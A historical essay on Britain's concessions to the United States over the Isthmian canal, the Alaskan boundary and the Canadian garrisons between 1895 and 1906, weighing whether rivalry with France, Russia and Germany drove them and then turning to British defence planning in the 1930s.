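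By July Lansdowne was using a similar argument. He told the Cabinet that the ban on fortifications had no practical value to Britain, and that Hay's more courteous approach allowed Britain to be less strict about the form of the treaty. But he worried about how it would look to give up so much so soon after the February despatch, so he decided to drop his objections gradually. The last difficulty was Britain's special obligation, which the Americans removed by offering to take sole responsibility for keeping the canal neutral. Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, predicted that the Americans would say Britain had yielded everything, and asked Lansdowne to have a despatch ready that would prove them wrong.

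#### The second treaty

Hay and Pauncefote signed the second treaty on 18 November 1901. It let the United States use military police to protect the canal. It no longer promised free passage "in time of war as in time of peace", and Lansdowne thought this omission let the Americans suspend the canal's neutrality during a war. He accepted it because he thought it made no practical difference. Hay told a friend that he had got everything he asked for.

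In November, Britain accepted most of what it had turned down in March. By refusing at first, it got a negotiated treaty instead of a set of demands, and it was no longer under an obligation that other countries did not share. Lansdowne marked the occasion with a speech about "our brothers across the ocean", although Adams finds no trace of this Anglo-Saxon feeling in Lansdowne's private letters.

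Pauncefote thought that Britain had given up nothing worth keeping, because Congress would have destroyed the 1850 treaty anyway. The thesis *Surrendering supremacy in the Western Hemisphere* argues that the United States was so much stronger in the region that Britain had no choice but to yield over both the canal and Alaska. The canal talks only partly support this. Britain refused once, and the Americans made new proposals without punishing it. But the refusal changed how Britain conceded much more than what it conceded.

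The Royal Navy's strategic position would weaken, since American warships would one day be able to move quickly between the Atlantic and the Pacific. The 1850 ban on dominating Central America also ended with the old treaty, a change that mattered more to the countries there than to Britain.

### The Alaskan boundary, 1897 to 1903

The border between Canada and Alaska became a serious issue in 1897, after prospectors found gold in the Yukon. An 1825 treaty between Britain and Russia, which then owned Alaska, said the line followed the mountains parallel to the coast and never ran more than ten marine leagues, about 35 miles, from the ocean. Explorers later discovered that the mountains did not form a continuous line.

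The treaty also did not make clear what "the coast" meant where long inlets cut into the land. If the border ran straight across the mouths of the inlets, Canada would own their upper ends, including the ports of Dyea and Skagway on the Lynn Canal, an inlet that was the natural route to the goldfields. If it ran around the inlets, the United States would have an unbroken strip of coast and Canada would have no harbour there. Americans had already settled in both ports.

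Britain had little at stake in Alaska itself. Its officials thought Canada's case weak, but Canada had sent more than 8,000 volunteers to fight the Boers, and ministers hoped to bind it more closely to the empire. They also feared that a clash between miners on the border could cause a crisis with Washington.

In 1900 Salisbury proposed that a completely independent tribunal rule on the inlets, but the Americans were never likely to let foreigners decide. In May 1901 Hay suggested a panel of six jurists, with each side appointing three. Sir Wilfrid Laurier, the Canadian Prime Minister, saw that the Americans could not lose, because at worst the panel would be tied. He asked for two members from each side and a fifth chosen jointly, but Washington refused. By January 1902 Laurier was ready to take money instead of territory, and that summer he gave up the claim to Dyea and Skagway.

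Meanwhile, Theodore Roosevelt had become President after William McKinley's assassination in September 1901. He considered the American claim beyond doubt and did not want to risk losing territory to a compromise. In May 1902 he told a British diplomat that Britain had been good to the United States in 1898, so he would leave Alaska alone until Britain's troubles in South Africa were over, "for then I am going to be ugly". London also received a report that he would send in troops if trouble broke out in the disputed area. Lansdowne wrote to a friend of Roosevelt that he would give a great deal to see the matter settled amicably.

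#### Roosevelt's judges

The two governments signed an agreement on 24 January 1903 to appoint "six impartial jurists", whose decision would be final. Roosevelt then appointed his Secretary of War, Elihu Root, and two senators. One of them, Henry Cabot Lodge, had spoken publicly against Canada's claim, and the other, George Turner, represented the state of Washington, in the Pacific north-west. The Canadians were outraged. The Colonial Office in London wondered whether Britain should withdraw from the agreement.

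Lansdowne called the news a terrible blow but insisted on going ahead. Britain had just lifted a naval blockade that it and Germany had imposed on Venezuela to collect debts. The blockade had angered the American public, and Lansdowne did not want another quarrel. On 3 March Britain formally confirmed the agreement before Canada had officially consented. Minto warned him that Canadians now suspected that London would sacrifice them for American friendship.

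Britain let Canada choose the three British members, and Laurier asked for two Canadians and Lord Alverstone, the Lord Chief Justice of England. If Alverstone sided with the Canadians, the panel would almost certainly be tied, and if he sided with the Americans, they would win. Canada could win only if one of Roosevelt's appointees voted for it.

Roosevelt tried to influence the result. In July he wrote to Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Supreme Court judge who was visiting Britain, and allowed him to show the letter to Chamberlain. Roosevelt wrote that if the panel failed, he would ask Congress for authority to draw the line himself. Chamberlain told Holmes that the letter was unworthy of the head of a great country. He also reported it immediately to Balfour, now Prime Minister, and suggested telling Alverstone.

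#### Alverstone's vote

The panel began work in London on 3 September, and Alverstone soon accepted the American case on the inlets, with good reason. Lansdowne thought the American argument on this point perfectly good, and in March Clifford Sifton, the Canadian minister who prepared his country's case, had written that winning would be extremely difficult. The panel still had to settle the width of the American strip of coast and the ownership of four islands in the Portland Channel, at the strip's southern end. Alverstone wanted a narrow strip and all four islands for Canada.

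On 14 October Balfour's private secretary, John Sandars, met Alverstone and seems to have stressed to him that the two sides had to settle. The same day, Choate told Lansdowne that Roosevelt would never agree to another arbitration. Alverstone gave way on 15 October. The decision, announced on 20 October, gave the United States the whole coastal strip and two of the four islands, and gave Canada the other two, Pearse and Wales. The two Canadian members refused to sign.

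Adams concludes that political pressure left Alverstone no alternative. That seems likely for the islands and the width of the strip, because Alverstone later told Balfour that he had yielded on certain minor matters when there would otherwise have been no settlement. Lansdowne's part is less clear. He admitted to Balfour on 16 October that he had not hidden from Alverstone how much the government wanted an agreement, but no record shows that the two men spoke before Alverstone changed his mind. But the Americans probably won the inlets, which mattered most, because they had the better legal case.

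One of the Canadian members, Allen Aylesworth, publicly accused Alverstone of abandoning the law for a compromise. Laurier made no public protest, but he told Minto privately that Britain had deliberately sacrificed Canadian interests. Minto predicted that the resentment would last. In the House of Lords, Lansdowne took comfort in military advice that the two lost islands were "of no strategical value whatever". Canada's main loss was its hope of a harbour on the route to the goldfields. Laurier had already given up the two most important ports, which Canada had never held, so the decision ended a claim but took no territory that Canadians occupied.

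### The withdrawal of garrisons and warships, 1904 to 1906

In this last case the United States demanded nothing. Britain withdrew its forces because it wanted them elsewhere, and the Canadian government offered to replace them. Canada had learnt from the Alaska boundary dispute that it could not count on British support against the Americans. *British Strategic Withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere, 1904-1906* (Wells 1968) dates the whole process to those three years.

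Few soldiers were involved, since less than one per cent of the regular army was in Canada in 1899. By the early 1900s British troops defended just two Canadian stations, Halifax on the Atlantic and Esquimalt on the Pacific. When Minto suggested in 1901 that Canada should take them over, one of Laurier's ministers objected that it would probably cost a million dollars. In 1902 a minister at the Admiralty suggested that Canada should contribute £300,000 a year to the Royal Navy, but Canada agreed to pay nothing.

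The decisions fell to the Committee of Imperial Defence, which Balfour had set up in December 1902 to plan for the whole empire's military needs. These were the main steps.

- **25 November 1903:** The Committee decides to keep enough troops in Bermuda, Jamaica and St Lucia to discourage European warships, but not to strengthen them against an American invasion.
- **11 December 1903:** The Canadian Minister of Militia, Sir Frederick Borden, offers to take over Halifax and Esquimalt, and the Committee responds favourably.
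- **8 July 1904:** It agrees to remove much of the strength of both garrisons.
- **22 November 1904:** It confirms that decision.
- **9 December 1904:** Minto tells the Committee that Laurier has formally asked to take over the defences.
- **July 1905:** Canada takes over Halifax, and Esquimalt ceases to be a military station.

The Committee did not rule out war with the United States, but it reasoned that without huge reinforcements the garrisons could not protect the coaling stations that British warships needed. Keeping the garrisons as they were would therefore achieve nothing. Lord Roberts, the army's most senior soldier, and Major-General Grierson, the Director of Military Operations, disagreed. They argued in a secret note that Halifax could probably hold off any American land attack early in a war. The Committee overruled them, but it wanted Halifax to remain strong enough to deter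 a fleet with battleships.

By the spring of 1905 Admiral Sir John Fisher had withdrawn Britain's Pacific squadron from Esquimalt, and the North Atlantic squadron was leaving Halifax. Fisher thought Britain was bound to lose a war with the United States over Canada. According to Lord Selborne, his superior at the Admiralty, he "would not spend one man or one pound" on defending it. Selborne would not go that far, and neither would Balfour, who thought everything depended on the cause of the war and on how strongly Canadians wanted to stay out of the United States.

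In April 1905 the Committee discussed stationing submarines at Halifax to reassure the Canadians. Fisher objected that the Americans would see that the submarines could only be meant for use against them, and the idea went no further. At the same meeting Balfour affirmed that Canada had a right to the support of the whole empire if it was in danger, a promise Britain had just made harder to keep. Lansdowne attended only two of the Committee's fourteen meetings on the defence of the Americas between 1903 and 1905, which suggests that he saw little danger.

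Canada now had to pay for its own coastal defence and rely more on American goodwill. If that goodwill failed, Britain could no longer respond quickly. But some observers thought Canada was impossible to defend in any case. The writer Goldwin Smith pointed to its open frontier of about 4,000 miles and said that a single hostile gunboat on Lake Superior could cut the Canadian Pacific Railway in two.

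### Where Britain did not give way, and what the four concessions cost

Adams finds that Lansdowne approached each dispute separately and judged how strongly the Americans felt before settling on a policy. He gave way when there was serious tension over something he did not consider vital. Some quarrels that aroused less anger were still unsettled when he left office in 1905.

One negotiation concerned the fisheries of Newfoundland, then a British colony separate from Canada. Its premier, Sir Robert Bond, wanted to let American fishermen buy bait in its ports if the United States admitted Newfoundland's fish free of duty. Canada objected because it hoped to use the same privilege in its own bargaining with Washington. Britain eventually allowed Bond to go ahead, and its ambassador signed a treaty with Hay in November 1902. Lodge led the opposition on behalf of the fishing port of Gloucester,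 Massachusetts, and by December Hay thought the treaty had no chance in the Senate. Britain had been willing to make a deal, and it kept its existing fishing rights because the Americans would not drop the duty in return.

The other concerned claims against the government of Hawaii, which the United States annexed in 1898. Britain began asking for arbitration of these claims in 1895 and was still asking ten years later.

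The table compares the four episodes.

| Episode | What the United States asked for | What Britain gave up | What Britain kept or gained | Who bore the main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuelan boundary, 1895–99 | Arbitration, and recognition of its right to insist on it | Its refusal to arbitrate | About nine-tenths of the disputed land | Venezuela |
| Central American canal, 1898–1901 | A canal under its sole control | Its right to a joint canal, the ban on forts and guaranteed passage in wartime | A general promise of neutrality, which it no longer had to guarantee | The Royal Navy, and Canada, which lost a bargaining counter |
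| Alaskan boundary, 1897–1903 | An unbroken strip of coast | Canada's claim to the inlets, and two small islands | Two larger islands, and an end to the dispute | Canada |
| Withdrawal of forces, 1904–06 | Nothing | Its troops at Halifax and Esquimalt, and its squadrons in the region | Ships and men for use elsewhere | Canada, which paid for its own defences and had less protection |

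## Did rivalry with Russia, France and Germany make those concessions cheap?

Rivals could make it more dangerous for Britain to refuse the Americans a strip of Alaskan coast, even though they could not change what the coast was worth to Britain. Britain would have had to face the Americans and its other rivals with the same ships and soldiers. Treisman thinks Britain gave way over Venezuela, the canal and Alaska probably because it needed its forces for more important crises elsewhere.

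He notes that the disputes coincided with the outbreak of the Boer War, and that France and Russia, allies since 1894, worried ministers more than the Boers did. The stakes were low, a war across the Atlantic could have been very damaging, and Britain expected its other challengers to be warlike. In his model, strong and weak governments both give way under those conditions, so other powers learn nothing about a government's resolve from its concessions.

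If he is right, the rivals must have been pressing Britain when it made the concessions, and ministers must have had those rivals in mind.

### How stretched were the army and the navy?

Britain needed 300,000 men in South Africa, more than its whole regular army, so it had to call on reservists, volunteers and men from the colonies.

Russia was meanwhile advancing in Asia. By the spring of 1898 it had obtained Port Arthur from China, and after the Boxer uprising of 1900 it occupied Manchuria and refused to leave. Adams writes that India was vastly unprepared for a determined Russian invasion and that its defence became an obsession of the Salisbury and Balfour governments. In June 1904 Admiral Fisher wrote to Balfour's private secretary about the Indian frontier: "For God's sake ask him to drop it!" A land war in India would have needed the same infantry as one in Canada.

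The navy had grown very fast. Earl Spencer, who had taken charge of the Admiralty in 1892, told the House of Lords in March 1905 that the navy had 74,100 men when he took office and 131,100 in 1904, according to Hansard (1905), the official record of Parliament. Annual spending on shipbuilding had risen from about £4.8 million to £15 million, and the navy's total budget had more than doubled in ten years. One of his successors, Viscount Goschen, had offered to give up a planned increase if the other powers would limit their own fleets, but they refused.

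On 29 December 1900 Lord Selborne, the new First Lord of the Admiralty, told the Chancellor, Hicks Beach, that Britain's navy must at least equal those of France and Russia combined. He left out the growing German, Japanese and American navies. Since Hicks Beach controlled the money, Selborne had reason to stress the danger. In an internal minute three months later, he wrote that Britain "ought certainly to defeat France and Russia".

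*The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906* traces this confidence to reports from British naval attachés, who found that Russia's Black Sea Fleet was out of commission for eight months a year and that some of its battleships had ancient guns and worn boilers. Rear Admiral Reginald Custance, the Director of Naval Intelligence, called the Russian navy "an artificial production incapable of standing up against a prolonged struggle at sea".

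The French had better sailors than the Russians, but each new navy minister tended to reverse his predecessor's plans. Jean de Lanessan ordered new battleships designed to fight other fleets. Camille Pelletan, who replaced him in 1902, preferred cruisers and submarines, and the battleships fell years behind schedule. The main French and Russian bases were also 2,000 miles apart, and each country doubted the other's usefulness as an ally.

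British commanders in the Mediterranean were much less confident. In November 1899 Fisher, then in command there, asked for eight or nine more battleships. Selborne complained that men like him drew up a balance sheet "in which we have no assets and the other party has no liabilities". The article argues that commanders naturally exaggerated the danger in their own waters. Fisher's later conduct supports this, since he rejected similar requests from others once he was running the whole navy.

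These reports weaken Treisman's case for the years after 1898, at least for the navy. They are much less relevant to the Venezuelan crisis. Until the mid-1890s, the Admiralty had little reliable information about the Russian fleet and was anxious about it. The earliest critical report the article cites dates from February 1898, two years after Salisbury gave way.

### Which rival was pressing, and when?

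Rivalry with Germany is the easiest to rule out as a reason for the early concessions, because Germany did not begin its great naval expansion until 1898. The two countries did quarrel during the Venezuelan crisis. On 3 January 1896, as Salisbury was deciding how to answer Cleveland, the Kaiser offended Britain by congratulating Paul Kruger, President of the Transvaal, on defeating the Jameson Raid, an armed incursion from British territory.

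For several years after that, British ministers hoped for German help. Joseph Chamberlain wanted Britain to join the alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy, and Britain and Germany made a limited agreement in August 1898. When Lansdowne became Foreign Secretary in November 1900, he told his ambassador in Berlin that Britain should make every effort to strengthen its good relations with Germany. As late as December 1902, the British and German navies were blockading Venezuela together.

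The Admiralty produced its first paper on war with Germany in August 1904. By January 1905 one of its committees assumed that Germany was Britain's most likely enemy, with Russia second.

Historians disagree about when the navy began to turn its attention to Germany. Arthur Marder, long the leading historian of the navy in this period, held that German shipbuilding profoundly affected British naval thinking from 1900. More recent historians, including Nicholas Lambert and Keith Neilson, say that France and Russia remained the main danger until about 1906. *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat* suggests that the Admiralty could focus on Germany earlier because it had a low opinion of the French and Russian fleets. On any of these views, Germany could have influenced the withdrawal of the garrisons but not the Venezuelan settlement.

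| Concession | When Britain made it | Who was pressing Britain | Who was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration over Venezuela | Early 1896 | France and Russia, and Germany briefly | The Boers, with whom war was more than three years away |
| An American canal | February 1900, with final terms in November 1901 | The Boers, France and Russia | Germany, whose help ministers still wanted |
| The Alaskan tribunal | January to October 1903 | Russia, in Manchuria and towards India | The Boers, who had made peace in May 1902 |
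| Withdrawal of garrisons and warships | 1904 to 1906 | Germany, and Russia until Japan defeated it in 1905 | France, after the agreement of April 1904 |

Treisman is only partly right that the disputes coincided with the Boer War. The canal negotiations did, but Cleveland sent his message nearly four years before the war, and Britain agreed to the Alaskan tribunal eight months after it ended. Roosevelt had promised to leave Alaska alone while Britain was still fighting in South Africa. The war may have delayed that dispute, but it can't explain why Britain gave way after the war was over.

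### What did ministers say when they gave way?

In a passage that Treisman quotes, Kennedy writes that the Cabinet and the press knew France and Russia were "lurking in the background" during the Venezuelan crisis. Their battle fleets together were almost as large as Britain's, and Kennedy asks whether Britain could allow itself "the luxury of quarrelling with the other powers". According to Treisman, Salisbury and his ambassador in Washington wanted a tougher line, which suggests that the pressure to settle came from Salisbury's colleagues. Some of them, like Balfour, strongly disliked the idea of fighting Americans. The threat from France and Russia was serious and came at the right time, so it could plausibly explain why Britain settled, but so could this reluctance to fight Americans.

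There is more direct evidence about the canal, and little of it mentions other rivals. Salisbury told Queen Victoria in February 1900 that the new treaty relaxed the old one "without injuring in any way the essential interests of Great Britain". In the Cabinet papers that Adams quotes, Lansdowne discusses how Congress would react, whether the treaty rights had any practical value and how Britain could yield without losing face. The Admiralty did raise the balance of naval power, but as an argument against the canal.

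The Cabinet's refusal of the Senate's amendments is the best evidence that the strain did not force Britain to accept whatever the Americans proposed. Ministers refused them in mid-December 1900, two weeks before Selborne's letter about France and Russia, when the Boers were still fighting and the Russians were in Manchuria. Britain was still at war in South Africa when it accepted most of the same terms eleven months later, but the Americans had changed how they asked and what they offered.

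However, refusing was not very dangerous. Lansdowne expected Congress to cancel an old treaty, not to send troops into Canada. The episode therefore shows that Britain would risk a diplomatic quarrel with the United States while overstretched, but it is weak evidence of whether Britain would have risked a war.

After the second canal treaty, British diplomats did see that their European rivals stood to lose if Britain and the United States became friends. Pauncefote reported from Washington in December 1901 that some of his foreign colleagues had been hoping the Senate would wreck the treaty, and with it Anglo-American friendship. If Britain now settled the Alaskan dispute as well, he wrote, "they will be in despair". Lansdowne replied that similar sources had been giving him "disinterested" warnings of the treaty's dangers, evidently using the word as a joke.

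In the Alaska dispute, Lansdowne was mainly worried about the Americans. He had expected them to tolerate the blockade of Venezuela, since they had not seriously objected to earlier European action against Guatemala and the Dominican Republic. One Congressman had told the British ambassador that Britain could "spank" Venezuela as long as it was quick. When the American public turned against the blockade, Lansdowne needed to repair relations. He had caused much of this pressure by acting alongside Germany, which he still saw as a possible friend.

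The withdrawal of the garrisons and warships is the concession most clearly connected with needs elsewhere, because Britain moved its forces to where it wanted them more. But when Selborne defended the changes in the Lords in 1905, he told Spencer that "the rise of the American Navy" had completely changed the position in the West Indies, and he did not mention a danger in Europe or Asia. Sir William White, the navy's former chief designer, had counted 13 battleships and 16 armoured cruisers under construction in American yards.

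Selborne said Britain would stop repairing ships at Halifax, Esquimalt and Jamaica in peacetime, and would send out men and machinery if war came. He also wanted to save money. The navy's budget for 1905–06 was £3.5 million lower than the year before, mostly because Britain was building fewer ships. In the same debate, Spencer said that Russia had lost at least five battleships and five cruisers in its war with Japan, and that the British fleet now far exceeded the two-power standard. So Britain was leaving its bases in the Americas just as Russia, one of its two traditional rivals, was losing its fleet.

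Crowe gave the plainest official statement of the general idea in his memorandum of January 1907. He wrote that rivalries between the powers "only too often compel the abandonment of a just cause", because a country that stood up for itself might give unfriendly neighbours the chance to attack. He argued that an understanding with France removed one such danger. This is the pressure that Treisman models, but Crowe was writing after the concessions to the United States and was not explaining them.

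### When did Britain stop counting the American navy?

In practice Selborne was already leaving the United States out of the two-power standard in December 1900, but ministers were much slower to exempt it in public. During the 1905 debate, three men who had run the Admiralty disagreed about what the standard meant. Spencer said it had always referred to France and Russia. Selborne said it had always meant the two strongest naval powers, whoever they were, and that in 1889 these had been France and Italy. Goschen thought the standard was "gone".

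Goschen's reason was that there were now too many navies. While Britain was fighting two powers, a third that had stayed neutral might threaten to join them. He mentioned new fleets across the Atlantic and in the Far East, and a power, evidently Germany, with twelve battleships in commission within a few hundred miles of the British coast. Selborne agreed that the neutrals mattered, but said he had never advocated a three-power standard because the country couldn't afford one.

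In November 1908 the Prime Minister, Herbert Asquith, accepted a definition under which Britain would have 10 per cent more capital ships, the largest warships, than the next two strongest powers combined. According to a speech in Hansard by Charles Craig, an opposition MP, Asquith did not exempt any country. But in the spring of 1909 Winston Churchill, the President of the Board of Trade, wrote in a published letter that Britain did not take the American navy into account when planning its own, because no "humanly conceivable" alliance against Britain would include it. Craig replied that war with the United States was highly improbable but not impossible.

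Britain therefore made all four concessions before a minister publicly ruled out war with the United States, and even then ministers took different positions. The concessions did not result from an earlier decision that the Americans were harmless. But settling the disputes helped ministers to ignore the fast-growing American fleet, so they did not have to build ships to match it.

### Why did Britain stand firm at Fashoda and fight the Boers?

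In 1898 General Kitchener was reconquering the Sudan when a small French expedition under Major Marchand raised its flag at Fashoda, on the Upper Nile. Britain claimed the whole region, and control of the Nile mattered for its position in Egypt and therefore for the Suez Canal. Britain mobilised its navy, and the French withdrew.

Treisman concludes from this that Britain would have found it harder to frighten off the French if it had been fighting the United States. He also concludes that Britain's concession over Venezuela in 1896 had not persuaded France that Britain would give way in Africa too.

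The navy's activity in North America gives some support to the first point. Since November 1897 Fisher, who commanded the squadron there, had been planning to capture St Pierre and Miquelon, two small French islands off Newfoundland, using British troops from Halifax. At the height of the Fashoda crisis he had a battleship and two cruisers at Halifax. The plan was never carried out, but he could hardly have considered it if he had needed those troops and ships to defend Halifax against the Americans.

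The second point is weaker, because France did challenge Britain two years after the Venezuelan concession. In Treisman's model, conceding to the first challenger should make the second accept the defender's demands without a confrontation. France instead sent an expedition into territory Britain claimed, and backed down only when it saw that Britain was ready to fight. Britain's reputation for resolve therefore survived the concession but was not enough to prevent the challenge.

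Britain also had other reasons to treat the two disputes differently. The Nile was far more important to it than the jungle on the border of British Guiana. The Admiralty also expected to win, and on 26 October 1898, during the Fashoda crisis, it told its Mediterranean commander that he should be able to defeat the French and Russian fleets before they could combine. Britain would probably have resisted at Fashoda even if it had still been on bad terms with Washington, though at greater risk.

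The Boer War is harder to reconcile with a policy of saving strength, because Britain sent its army to South Africa while France and Russia were still its rivals. Ministers thus did not always choose their fights with the whole empire in mind. They considered it more in the Americas than in South Africa, where they expected a much smaller war than the one that followed.

The United States stayed neutral during the Boer War, although many Americans sympathised with the Boers. President McKinley received the Boer envoys politely but refused to press for mediation. Adams thinks Britain's friendly attitude during the Spanish-American War of 1898 helped, along with practical politics and a feeling of common race. American neutrality mattered a good deal to Britain, whose war was unpopular almost everywhere in Europe. But the United States had declared its neutrality before Britain made any concession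 over the canal, so the canal treaty cannot have been the reason for it.

### Settling with the rivals themselves

Between 1902 and 1907 Britain also came to terms with Japan, France and Russia. Lansdowne seems to have intended something like this from the start. In his first days at the Foreign Office he wrote to the British ambassadors in Berlin, Paris and Washington, telling each that he wanted good relations with the government there.

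The alliance with Japan in January 1902 eased the pressure on the British fleet in the Far East. If either ally went to war with one power in the region, the other would stay neutral, but it would have to fight if a second power joined the enemy. In effect, Japan could face Russia without France joining in, and Britain did not have to match both Russia and France in Chinese waters on its own.

The alliance also created a new danger, because when Japan and Russia went to war in February 1904, Britain's ally was fighting France's ally. Lansdowne had wanted to help Japan as the war approached, but the Cabinet overwhelmingly rejected this, the only time after 1902 that he and his colleagues disagreed. In October 1904 Russian warships on their way to the Far East fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, which brought Britain closer to war.

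Britain had already made a bargain with France over Egypt and Morocco when it reached a similar one with Russia in August 1907. The new agreement gave Russia a sphere of influence in northern Persia and Britain one in the south-east, on the approach to India. Russia accepted that Afghanistan lay outside its influence, and both sides agreed to keep out of Tibet.

Britain settled with France and Russia as well as with the Americans, which suggests that it did not give way to the Americans only to be stronger against the other two. It was trying to reduce its total number of possible enemies, and in this wider sense the agreements support the argument from overstretch. They fit less well with Treisman's idea of appeasing one challenger to deter the next, which describes Fashoda better than it describes the years after 1902.

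The terms also differed. France and Russia both gave something in return, while the Americans gave very little, probably in part because Britain had less to bargain with in the Americas.

### Would Britain have given way without its rivals?

Canada was Britain's greatest weakness in any war with the United States, and its long frontier would have been just as exposed even if the European powers had been friendly to Britain. In November 1901 Goldwin Smith, who thought Canada impossible to defend, told the politician Sir Charles Dilke that British diplomacy had no force left on the American continent. He thought that if the Americans took less than they could, they did so out of respect for international law and concern for their own reputation.

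In 1896 Britain could still expect to beat the American fleet. France and Russia mattered most then, because they were the main reason Britain could not safely use its naval superiority, which was its greatest advantage. By 1905 American yards were building so many battleships that the United States was a serious naval power itself, and Britain would have had good reason to leave its western bases even without a rival in Europe.

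Trade also discouraged a quarrel with the United States. British Guiana made a tariff agreement with the Americans in July 1899, and by late 1900 they accounted for 39 per cent of the colony's trade. A war would have ruined some of the colonies Britain had a duty to defend.

It is less clear that ministers could be sure American aims were limited. Olney had cast doubt on Britain's right to Canada in his note, and in 1886 an American senator had told the British minister in Washington that most people expected the United States to absorb it eventually. The *Saturday Review*, a British weekly, warned at the time that "perpetual surrender only means further demands".

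Treisman answers that warning with the work of the political scientist Stephen Rock, who found no evidence that the Americans made harsher demands because Britain had given way. In January 1896 the *Philadelphia Press* wrote that no American had dreamed of attributing Britain's moderation over Venezuela to cowardice. This indicates that the concessions did not encourage the Americans much, but ministers did not have that evidence when they made them.

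The most convincing alternative explanation for Britain's concessions over the canal and Alaska is that the stakes were small. Neither dispute would have been worth a war even if Britain had had no other enemies. Its rivals may have made it settle sooner or bargain less hard, but it would probably have conceded the main points anyway.

Venezuela is different because Britain changed its policy within weeks of a threat, before it knew how much land it would lose. The danger of fighting the Americans while France and Russia were also rivals probably made a real difference there.

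### Was Britain really in decline?

Kennedy's account of these years is part of his larger argument that Britain's industrial lead was shrinking while its commitments were not. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg takes a similar view in *The Weary Titan*. He finds that British officials between 1895 and 1905 were slow to recognise the country's relative decline and dealt with it piecemeal.

Other historians doubt that Britain was so weak. In a 1991 issue of the *International History Review*, Keith Neilson argued that historians had greatly exaggerated Britain's decline before 1914. John Ferris described Britain as the strongest power in the world even in the 1920s, and Gordon Martel questioned how historians measured power. Epstein (2015) argues that the usual story of decline relies to a surprising extent on Marder, whose archival research and ideas were weaker than most people realise.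 She thinks more recent work makes the story hard to maintain.

The Admiralty's low opinion of the French and Russian fleets supports the doubters, as does the naval budget, which Parliament more than doubled in a decade. Selborne's letter of December 1900 looks like a confession of weakness when read alone, but less so alongside his private confidence a few months later.

But Britain could be overstretched without being in decline. Neilson doubts that it was declining but still sees France and Russia as serious dangers until 1906. Selborne believed that Britain, which had the world's strongest navy, could defeat France and Russia together if the Americans stayed out of the war. He also believed that it could not afford to prepare against three powers.

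## What did British planners think they could defend in the 1930s?

Selborne could plan against France and Russia because he left the United States out of his calculations. By the end of 1937 the Chiefs of Staff had to plan against Germany, Italy and Japan, though six years earlier Britain had officially expected no major war.

### From no enemy to two, 1931 to 1935

Under the Ten Year Rule, which dated from 1919, the armed forces had to assume that the British Empire would fight no major war for ten years. The Committee of Imperial Defence reaffirmed the rule in June 1931. Japan moved into Manchuria that September and attacked Shanghai early in 1932. According to *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of Britain's official war history, the government found that it could not protect its interests in Shanghai without risking a war it was not ready to fight. The Chiefs of Staff called this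 "the writing on the wall" and asked ministers to cancel the rule. Ministers did so in 1932 but put off rearming. The country was in a slump, much of the public opposed anything that looked like preparation for war, and a disarmament conference was meeting in Geneva.

In 1914 the army could mobilise six infantry divisions and one cavalry division in less than three weeks. By the early 1930s it could manage one infantry division and one cavalry brigade. A 1930 treaty limited the navy to 50 cruisers, though naval experts thought it needed at least 70 to protect trade. No port in the empire had guns that could outrange a modern cruiser.

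Germany left the League of Nations in 1933, after Hitler took power. In November the Cabinet set up the Defence Requirements Committee to find the worst gaps in the country's defences. Its members were the three Chiefs of Staff, the Cabinet Secretary, and the senior officials of the Treasury and the Foreign Office. They started from the Committee of Imperial Defence's view that the chief danger, for the moment, was Japan in the Far East. But they soon decided that Germany was the greater danger in the long run, and called it the "ultimate potential enemy". The army's staff thought Germany might be ready for war by 1938 or 1939.

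In February 1934 the committee proposed capital spending of about £71 million over five years, roughly half of it on the army. It wanted an expeditionary force of four infantry divisions, a cavalry division and a tank brigade that could leave for the Continent within a month. With French and Belgian help, this force would keep the Germans out of the Low Countries, where British fighters and observation posts could make London easier to defend. The committee also wanted to finish an air force plan dating from 1923. An Air Ministry review, excerpted in The National Archives' *Extract from a review dated 1935 covering defence policy, 1923-1935* (1935), gives the aim as being able, "in alliance with France, to meet the German menace".

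Ministers agreed that the Low Countries were important but did not accept the cost of defending them. They cut the committee's proposed spending by about a third and the army's share by about half, and chose a larger air force than the committee had asked for. The preference for aircraft matched a proposal by Neville Chamberlain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, which also meant spending less on defence against Japan. Gibbs, in *Grand Strategy*, the official history of rearmament, suggests that Chamberlain shaped defence policy earlier than one would expect even of a Chancellor.

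The new air plan, Scheme A, provided for 500 bombers and 336 fighters at home by early 1939, but very little for reserves. A German agent who worked out how many aircraft British factories could build would have realised that the Air Ministry's goods were, in the official history's phrase, "nearly all in the shop window". Scheme C, which replaced it in 1935, had 70 bomber squadrons. Thirty would fly light bombers that could not reach any worthwhile target in Germany from British airfields, and another twenty could reach the Ruhr but not Berlin. These fifty squadrons needed bases on the Continent, but ministers had just halved the money for the army that was supposed to secure those bases.

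### The fleet that would sail to Singapore

Britain planned to counter Japan by building a naval base at Singapore and keeping most of its battleships in Europe until it needed them in the East. The *Minutes of Meeting to discuss Defence Questions* (1937) record Lord Chatfield, the head of the navy and chairman of the Chiefs of Staff, explaining this plan to ministers from Australia and New Zealand on 1 June 1937. The New Zealanders had asked why Britain could not keep a fleet in the Far East in peacetime. Chatfield replied that matching Japan's navy would take two-thirds of the battle fleet, that Japan would regard the move as a challenge, and that Singapore would need dockyards as large as those of Portsmouth and Devonport combined. He added that a European war might start more suddenly than one in the Pacific.

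The Chiefs expected the fleet to arrive 53 days after receiving its orders if it went through the Suez Canal, or 70 days if it went round the Cape of Good Hope. They planned for 70. Singapore's food and war stores would last 60 days, enough if the fleet took the short route but not the long one. A hostile Italy could force the fleet to avoid the Mediterranean, leaving Singapore short of supplies before help came. The Chiefs were already considering larger reserves. Their estimates of the fleet's arrival did not allow for politicians delaying the order to sail.

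They had also decided that the Mediterranean was the commitment to sacrifice, and told ministers that "no anxieties or risks connected with our interests in the Mediterranean" should stop the fleet from going east. Malta and Cyprus might fall, but Chatfield thought Britain could recover its position in the Mediterranean later, whereas he doubted it could ever recover the Pacific.

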